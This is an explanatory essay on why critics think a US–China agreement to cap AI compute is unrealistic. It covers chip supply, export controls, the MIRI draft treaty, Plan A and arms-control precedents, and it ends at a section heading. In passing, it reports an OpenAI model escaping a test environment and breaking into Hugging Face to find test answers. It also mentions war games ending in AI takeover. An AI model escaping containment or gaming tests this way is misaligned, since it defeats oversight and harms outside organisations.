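# Why critics consider a US–China agreement to limit AI computing power unrealistic

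## How AI chips became a way to control AI, and why China matters

A US–China compute agreement is a proposed deal in which the two governments would limit, count and inspect the computing power used for advanced AI. Its supporters fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They want the two leading countries to slow down together. Critics call this unrealistic, arguing that Washington and Beijing will not agree, that China would not comply if they did, and that a country that slows down while its rival does not will lose. Both sides accept that advanced AI depends on chips that very few companies can make.

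### What compute is and why governments can count it

Compute is the capacity to do very large amounts of arithmetic. Developers train an AI model by feeding data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the network's outputs. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

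An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, does at most roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, it would need almost 8,000 years to do the arithmetic for training Grok 4. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Frontier developers therefore buy specialised chips in large numbers and wire them together in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts a frontier project at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the H100's launch price of $34,000 and roughly 1,000 watts a chip, a hundred thousand cost $3.4 billion and draw about 100 megawatts.

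Compute governance means controlling AI development by controlling, counting or monitoring these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard argument for it. A large cluster of chips is detectable because it fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand one over, whereas people can copy an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost. Chips and the operations they perform are quantifiable, so one party can report a number and another can check it. Finally, a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production.

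The same paper also lists the limits of controlling compute. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, some narrow models are dangerous without needing much compute, and controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply. Compute is a proxy for what governments care about, and it is attractive because the alternatives are harder to control.

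### Who makes the chips

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. TSMC then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that keep the processor supplied with data. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of this memory. The finished chips go into data centres, more of them in the United States than anywhere else.

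China has its own company at most of these steps, but each one is behind. The comparison below draws mainly on Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

| Step | United States and its partners | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei; its best 2026 chip has about half the H100's arithmetic speed |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC; about half TSMC's transistor density |
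| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT; about two generations behind, with little capacity |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No domestic machine likely until after 2030 |
| Largest data centres | SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee | Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity |

Memory is the tightest constraint for now. In 2025, Huawei relied partly on foreign memory and on processor dies from TSMC, much of it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's strength is further upstream. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). It has answered American chip controls by restricting rare earths, the metals used in those magnets.

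### How much compute each country has

Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, and it probably overstates Huawei's computing power because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

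China's share of the world's installed compute is larger than that, because it also buys foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. An older count, of large chip clusters in May 2025, put China's share at 15%.

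Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The plausible range for the smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American law allows. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than is located in China, though nobody has a firm figure for how much more.

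### Thresholds, export controls and agreements

Governments can use control over AI chips to regulate their own companies, to restrict a rival country, or to limit AI jointly with that rival. The term "compute governance" covers all three uses.

A training-compute threshold is a domestic rule that places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, such as reporting the run or testing the model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. Grok 4 exceeded both. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, explains that a threshold identifies which systems should face further scrutiny. A government can adopt one without foreign consent,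 but it doesn't bind other governments.

The United States and its allies use export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. These controls are meant to leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have. They do not require China's consent, and they do not limit what American developers do.

Under a compute agreement, each government would accept restrictions on chips in its own territory and let the other check, to some degree, that it was complying. Nobody has tried this. The United States has instead repeatedly used export controls, changing direction several times.

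### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The first US export controls in this field covered chipmaking equipment and particular Chinese companies. In October 2022, the Biden administration extended them to advanced AI chips in general. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay that opposes the policy, traces it to two sources. One was compute governance, which developed among people worried about the safety of advanced AI from any developer. The other was a belief in Washington that the United States should exploit "choke points", technologies that a rival cannot do without. According to the essay, a general concern about misuse narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022.

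Officials tightened the rules in 2023 and later added more Chinese companies and manufacturing tools to the lists. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have governed exports of advanced chips to most of the world, partly to stop Chinese firms from reaching them through third countries, and it included limited measures against cloud rental. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect.

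Policy towards China itself tightened, then loosened. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it partly relented later that year. On December 8 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a notice of January 13, put this into practice by having officials review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security conditions.

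By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to figures released by Congress and reported in Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026). If most were H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, those licences covered about as much compute as Huawei will make in all of 2026. But far fewer chips arrived, partly because Beijing was issuing its own import licences. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and in July a Commerce official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

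Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The package is not yet law, but one of its bills would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.

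### How the controls bear on an agreement

Export controls work without Beijing's consent, but a compute agreement would require Beijing to declare its chips, accept checks and believe that Washington was not seeking a permanent lead. It is hard to pursue both at once, as the politics of 2026 show. In July, Beijing denounced the congressional measures as a threat to global supply chains. In September, when Xi Jinping came to meet Trump, Senate Democrats pressed the president over his dealings with China.

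The Cairo Review essay treats the conflict as nearly absolute. It argues that American policy has blocked any international regime for AI safety, since no rules can be globally acceptable without China's government and companies. The point about China's participation is persuasive, but the claim that American policy blocked such a regime is weaker, because the essay does not show that Beijing would have accepted limits on its own AI without the controls.

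There is also a case that controls help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They add that strong controls, combined with very good security around trained models, might make an agreement unnecessary for a time, because if frontier development could happen only in the United States, American law alone could govern it. Washington can also trade controls for concessions. Tan notes that it has already secured access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending newly expanded export rules, though he thinks this leverage is waning as Chinese companies turn to domestic chips.

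That shift also matters for an agreement. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), reads China's new five-year plan as a response to the controls, with Beijing pooling its scarce compute and trying to get more work out of it. Other contributors stress the plan's push for self-reliance in chips. A chip that China designs, fabricates and installs at home never passes through a company that Washington can regulate, so the United States can't withhold it or easily count it. This problem is small at Huawei's present output but grows as Chinese production does.

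### Why a regime needs both countries

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could all obstruct the supply of chips, but none of them trains many frontier models. The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to figures Dror Poleg compiled from Epoch AI's database up to August 2026. An agreement without the United States would therefore leave out most of the world's AI compute, along with the companies that design most AI chips.

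A regime without Beijing would leave out much less, perhaps a tenth, but that is still too much to ignore. Huawei's Horinger site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. On paper, that is enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks at full speed, or about three months at a more realistic two-fifths of full speed, though Huawei's software might make it take longer. A run of that size no longer leads the field when American developers are free to build, but if they stopped and China did not, Chinese developers would need only time to catch up and pass them.

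## The case for a US–China compute agreement

People who want a compute agreement accept that a country that pauses AI development alone will lose its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Supporters therefore want Washington and Beijing to stop together and then bring in all other countries.

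### From a voluntary pause to a treaty

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Time* that six months was far too short. He wanted a limit on training compute that would be lowered over the years, tracking of every AI chip sold, and an international agreement that governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres as a last resort. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction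 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories worry mostly about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody can look at the billions of numbers inside a trained model and tell what it will do in a situation it has not met before. Scher and colleagues argue that people can recover from alignment failures while AI is weak but may not be able to once it outthinks them. They rely on expert opinion for the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey can't measure the actual risk, but the case for a halt only requires that the risk be more than negligible.

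Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments should not want a race to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first, but conclude that a race would make great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will, so reliable inspections could be enough to stop the race.

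The case for an agreement depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. A president who badly wants to win and puts the chance of losing control of it at 1% still faces a prisoner's dilemma. He would be tempted to cheat even if he were certain China was complying.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep using today's models.

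The ceiling is low. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as it allows, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. Even the European Union's threshold for extra duties is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They leave the exact figures to negotiators.

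To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate existing AI chips and consolidate them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those facilities. That limit fits the ceiling fairly well, since 16 H100s running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²², the threshold for needing approval, in under four days, so a small owner could easily carry out such a run without permission.

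The search for chips would draw on sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would have to determine whether a data centre was training a new model or running a finished one to answer users (inference).

A limit on compute alone would not restrain AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would match one that uses about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. A single advance can bring a larger gain than an average year of progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore prohibit research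 that leads towards more capable general AI or makes cheating easier to hide. It would still allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

The restrictions on algorithm research are the most intrusive part of the draft agreement and probably the hardest to enforce, because a better algorithm can exist in one person's notes. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and restrict permitted training runs to a list of approved methods, so that using an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

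An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that the treaty can change quickly, and they expect each power to rely on its own intelligence as well as joint inspections. The two countries would then encourage others to join by offering security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and would use sanctions if those offers failed. Members could also disrupt the project of any country that was building superintelligence anyway. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

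Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will is absent, judging that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, tightening the rules in stages, and having the full text of an agreement ready in case leaders change their minds.

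Waiting is a problem because the treaty suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once a model can do much of AI research by itself, governments have to control inference as well as training, which means monitoring far more chips more closely. Models may reach that point soon. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the law and national security publication Lawfare that AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though it had not fully automated their research.

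### Plan A

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On July 9, 2026, he and five co-authors published Plan A, which would allow much more AI than the MIRI draft. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fear that the other is cutting corners.

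Plan A is a year-by-year story in which a US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's accompanying announcement, presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

| Period | Events in the Plan A scenario |
| --- | --- |
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a transparency law, and AI comes to dominate the presidential campaign |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up verification |
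| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and put it to work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Researchers solve alignment, and superintelligence follows |

(Kokotajlo has also placed the long pause in the late 2030s, when the countries reach the limit of what they can control.)

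Without a deal, a US president has little room to slow AI development. Kokotajlo estimates that the American lead is about six months. The United States could spend a few of those months on safety, or it could try to lengthen its lead through stricter export controls, sabotage or even strikes on Chinese data centres. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, he argues that a few months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment and that even ten years might be too few without help from AI.

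The mid-2030s pause is meant to allow time for AI to help with alignment research. AI at the level of the best human experts could do vast amounts of this research, while guards, monitoring systems and rival AIs could still confine it to its data centres if it turned out to be hostile. Those safeguards would not contain a superintelligence. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

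Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, economies grow so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The forecast is extreme, but it explains why the AI Futures Project thinks people who want the benefits of AI could support the plan.

#### Controlling the chips

The two governments would begin with the supply of new chips. They could order the companies that design and make them to ship only to licensed customers, and both could post inspectors in the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, calls this step easy. It is easy only if Taiwan and the other chipmaking countries cooperate. Kokotajlo, more cautiously, expects negotiators to consult those countries from the start.

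Officials would next trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, whose size makes them hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could find 98.5% of the chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that both sides could audit. Some of these data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. The chips there would have slow connections to one another, which makes large-scale training very inefficient. New models would come from separate research data centres with auditors from several countries.

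#### Research transparency

Companies would have to publish what happens in the research data centres, including each model's design, how they train it and what values they try to give it. Kokotajlo prefers this to periodic visits from government auditors, who might miss a dangerous experiment or accept a false explanation. Companies would also have a month between visits in which to deceive them. Rival companies and outside scientists would watch the published logs and have good reason to complain about any problems. Publication would also expose a company that secretly trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate.

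The policy would also help laggards catch up. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because it wants several companies in several countries to reach the frontier. An American official might see the policy as giving the country's best algorithms to China. Kokotajlo replies that much of this knowledge already leaks, and that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout.

MIRI would stop much of the research on algorithms, while Plan A would publish it and let governments object to particular lines of work. Some readers of the AI Futures Project announcement who favour a complete halt complained that open research would eventually produce an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. One of the plan's creators replied that he was open to tougher limits if there were the political will, but that restricting what researchers may tell each other would also make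 it harder for the public to judge the risks. Kokotajlo admits that total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough.

Plan A has no world regulator. Each country would govern its own companies and handle disputes through ordinary diplomacy, backed by the threat of tariffs and other pressure. In a reply to the LessWrong post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's creators conceded that the arrangement was "relatively structureless" beyond transparency and a way to destroy chips, but argued that it would still be a large improvement on a race.

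#### Destroying the new compute

Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres, so if the deal broke down after several years, they would start racing again with far more chips. A complete halt would avoid this danger. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute makes AI research three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. At that speed, a final stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 would take five or six weeks.

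The AI Futures Project proposes making all compute built after the deal easy to destroy. Each country's new chips would regularly need a code from the other country and would stop working without it. For anyone who distrusts such a switch, the project also suggests a cruder method, in which each country builds its new data centres near the other's territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's nearby data centres, but the owners would presumably destroy the chips first. Both countries would be left with roughly the compute they had when they signed, without having fired missiles at each other's territory.

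Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. A government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and much of its economy with them, so it might prefer to let a violation pass. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has raised this problem, would rather freeze data centre construction and let software improve, so that unused computing power doesn't build up. Kokotajlo finds that alternative reasonable. He also defends the severe consequences of retaliation, because he doesn't want governments to destroy data centres over a tariff. The threat would deter only actions that a great power feared more than an economic crash, and Kokotajlo accepts that it would not deter some dangerous decisions.

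#### Is this a surveillance state?

Several readers of Plan A objected that tracking every AI chip would amount to a global panopticon. The objection was common enough that the same blogger answered it in a separate Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A's rules would apply mainly to chipmakers and the owners of very large data centres. Kokotajlo estimates that these data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress, so nobody would need to inspect laptops.

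The MIRI draft is more vulnerable to this criticism. A limit of 16 chips would affect universities and small companies, and the research ban would require governments to monitor individual scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They consider the present course worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

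### Why China might sign

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for Beijing to agree. The first is that Chinese leaders, much like American ones, fear that AI is moving too fast and may disrupt their society, and they can't rule out that it will escape control. The second is that China is behind. If the race continues, the United States will probably reach superintelligence first, and even a six-month gap could decide the balance of power, so an "enforced tie" is better for China than a probable defeat.

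The argument from weakness could persuade even a government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI. But that government would have to believe that superintelligence is only a few years away and that China will not catch up before then. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that Chinese leaders believe either. He thinks they probably expect time to favour China and don't take loss of control very seriously, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both views.

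He expects events to change their minds. In July 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment, and it broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Beijing might be frightened by more incidents like this, or by a few more years in which American companies stay ahead because they have more chips.

The agreement would also leave the United States with several times as much compute as China, although China would gain access to published research and the right to advance at the same pace. Beijing might reasonably ask what would happen to China if the deal ended. Each side's power to destroy the other's new chips would partly address this concern, but the original American advantage would remain.

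Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made an agreement less likely, mainly because of smuggling. If both governments wanted a deal, China would have to show the US where its chips were. It couldn't do that if it didn't know where the smuggled ones had gone, and the US would suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

He guesses that Washington is less likely than Beijing to want a deal, because it is ahead. He offers American officials three reasons to want one anyway. They might lose control of the AI. A president or chief executive who commanded an army of superintelligent systems might end American democracy. And rivals who expected to be powerless within months might start a war. Plan A therefore requires that Chinese leaders expect to lose the race and that American leaders fear these outcomes.

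### The odds its authors give it

Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo's own figure was 15%. His interviewer at Lawfare said in August that after the Hugging Face incident, Kokotajlo raised it to 18% and cut his estimate of the chance of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. He was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

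Even with Plan A in force, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. His figures together imply about a 15% chance that the world adopts the plan and also avoids disaster. These are personal judgements that nobody can test against a record of similar cases. Still, the plan's leading advocate agrees with critics that a deal is improbable. Unlike them, he thinks it is likely enough to work towards and that every alternative he has examined is worse.

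Kokotajlo bases his optimism partly on history. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and then they coordinated their war efforts while still spying on each other. He imagines a compute agreement working in a similar way, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He also points to about 100 war games his team has run. In a fair number, the players representing Washington and Beijing agreed to shut down their data centres, though usually after an AI had escaped.

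In about ten other games, the organisers told players at the start that both countries wanted something like Plan A. These games went better on average, but roughly two ended in an AI takeover after a new administration abandoned the restraints. Such games can expose weaknesses in a plan, but they are poor evidence that governments would adopt it, because the players don't have to answer to voters, companies or a Politburo.

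Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should restrain its own companies before seeking a deal with China. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the scenario conceded too much to the idea of a race by having the United States wait for China before regulating anything important, and Kokotajlo now largely agrees. He thinks that acting first would make an American offer to Beijing more credible and would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much American work. Under this approach, the United States would seek a deal only if Chinese companies raced ahead anyway. On August 5 his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic rules, and on September 30 he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

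## The argument that arms control with China cannot work

Plan A presents a deal with China as unlikely but worth pursuing. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), argues that the United States should not pursue one at all. Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They put the chance that any treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

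Critics make four claims. The first is that Washington and Beijing have incompatible goals for the world. The second is that a treaty would bind only Washington. The third is that Beijing would welcome a treaty for that reason, and because it is behind. The fourth is that AI is a general industrial capability, which no treaty can cap the way treaties have capped missiles. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

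### Can enemies agree on limits?

Dodge and Hochberg see AI as a means of deciding who shapes the world order. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party is planning to invade Taiwan and investing in technology to serve such aims, so it will undermine any rule that holds it back. Their underlying idea comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). According to LibraryCat's summary of the book, Gray's "arms control paradox" is that the more nations want to fight one another, the less interest they have in serious limits on weapons, so agreements are impossible between enemies and unimportant between friends.

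In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official who works at the same institute as Dodge, applies the thesis to today's rivals. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. It might want them with Russia and China, but those countries are trying to overturn the order Washington is trying to keep. He thinks it unrealistic to expect Beijing to limit a military build-up that serves this goal.

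The standard reply predates Gray's book. In his 1991 essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis argued that hostile states almost always share some military interests, because both can lose the same war. Two nuclear powers might each prefer peace and still fight if each feared that the other was about to strike first. An agreement that makes a first strike less rewarding helps both, however much they dislike each other. Even during the Second World War, the two sides held back from using poison gas.

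The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic arms while they were enemies. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles and let inspectors confirm their destruction. Neither government had to stop seeking an advantage to reach these agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of the ABM negotiations, finds that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once, which could include both stability and advantage. So a compute agreement isn't ruled out just because China would seek an advantage from it.

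Gray's followers cannot consistently dismiss these treaties as unimportant, because they also complain that the ABM Treaty led the United States to cut back its work on missile defence. They could argue more convincingly that real progress came only once the hostility had faded. Jervis himself thought that arms control had succeeded mainly because the Soviet Union was changing from within, and that obstacles which had been enormous under Brezhnev vanished under Gorbachev. Scholars still disagree about how much Cold War arms control was worth, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022).

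With AI, it is less clear that the two governments see a common danger. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. A government that expects a decisive lead has no reason to accept monitoring, and inspections can't create one. Supporters of an agreement see the common danger as either country losing control of its AI. If leaders in both countries came to believe that, they would have something to negotiate about even if they were as hostile as Gray assumed.

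### Would either government sign?

When Plan A came out in July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sorted the criticism into ten objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The first two are "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". Others are that the scenario misunderstands the race, that its controls on chips are authoritarian, that alignment is either too easy to need the plan or too hard for it to work, and that the plan depends on too many unlikely events. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A, but he wants people to take it seriously. He answers the first two objections with "Not with that attitude" and says that anyone who believes them should work on an alternative. That is reasonable advice to campaigners, but it isn't evidence that either government would sign.

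A commentator called Yishan thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would refuse any deal that enshrined American superiority. Another, Prakash, adds that Americans will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the two governments could not agree on any terms. This objection applies to Plan A, which would preserve the American lead in compute. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, even a wise and cooperative American government probably couldn't offer equality without getting a great deal in return.

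Mowshowitz still doesn't think this settles the matter. He argues that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day they were signed, and that in January 2020 almost nobody expected governments to order lockdowns or hand out trillions in cash. The pandemic does show how far a frightened government will go at home, but the US could send its citizens money without relying on China's good faith. The history of arms control supports his view better, because governments sometimes struck bargains that observers had dismissed as unrealistic.

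### Would only one side obey?

Dodge and Hochberg's second claim is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty and companies would more or less obey it, whereas China's ruling party stands above the law and could tell its laboratories to carry on. They say China already uses state power to escape its obligations under trade agreements while taking the access to foreign markets that those agreements provide. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for Lawfare, Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer (2025) likewise argue that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

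Dodge (2026), in the book-length study *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the United States has kept to the terms of the treaty banning all nuclear tests since the 1990s, even though the Senate rejected it. Russia and China signed the treaty and, she says, have active testing programmes anyway. But American governments can leave agreements they have signed. President Trump left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty in his first term, after Russian violations, and the United States could also leave a compute agreement if it chose to.

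Dodge and Hochberg also point out that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025, the same year China's premier proposed a global body for AI cooperation. The episode is good evidence of hostility, but weaker evidence about whether China would comply with an arms control agreement, because the hackers were not breaking one. Critics have to turn to older cases for evidence about compliance.

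#### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's armed forces after the First World War. Germany began evading it almost at once, moving arms factories abroad, describing its tanks as tractors and building warships larger than the treaty allowed. For several years, British and French inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany at any time, and they found clear evidence of violations. Dodge quotes Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and disarmament campaigner, who concluded that after 1925 the other powers could have enforced the treaty but lacked the will.

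In the 1930s Britain negotiated a naval treaty that allowed Germany a large new fleet, and Germany broke it. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it was actually 41,700. The British naval planner who answered questions about the ship's size had helped negotiate the treaty, and he said the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected higher estimates from its own intelligence service, and did not accept the ship's true size until about seventeen months after the Royal Navy sank it.

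The victors imposed Versailles on a defeated Germany and accepted no comparable restraint in return, whereas under a compute agreement China would give up its freedom to build in exchange for the same concession from the United States. The naval treaty can't be dismissed on those grounds, because Germany signed it freely. The German case best shows how officials behave once they have staked their reputations on an agreement, because those involved had the evidence and preferred not to believe it.

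#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

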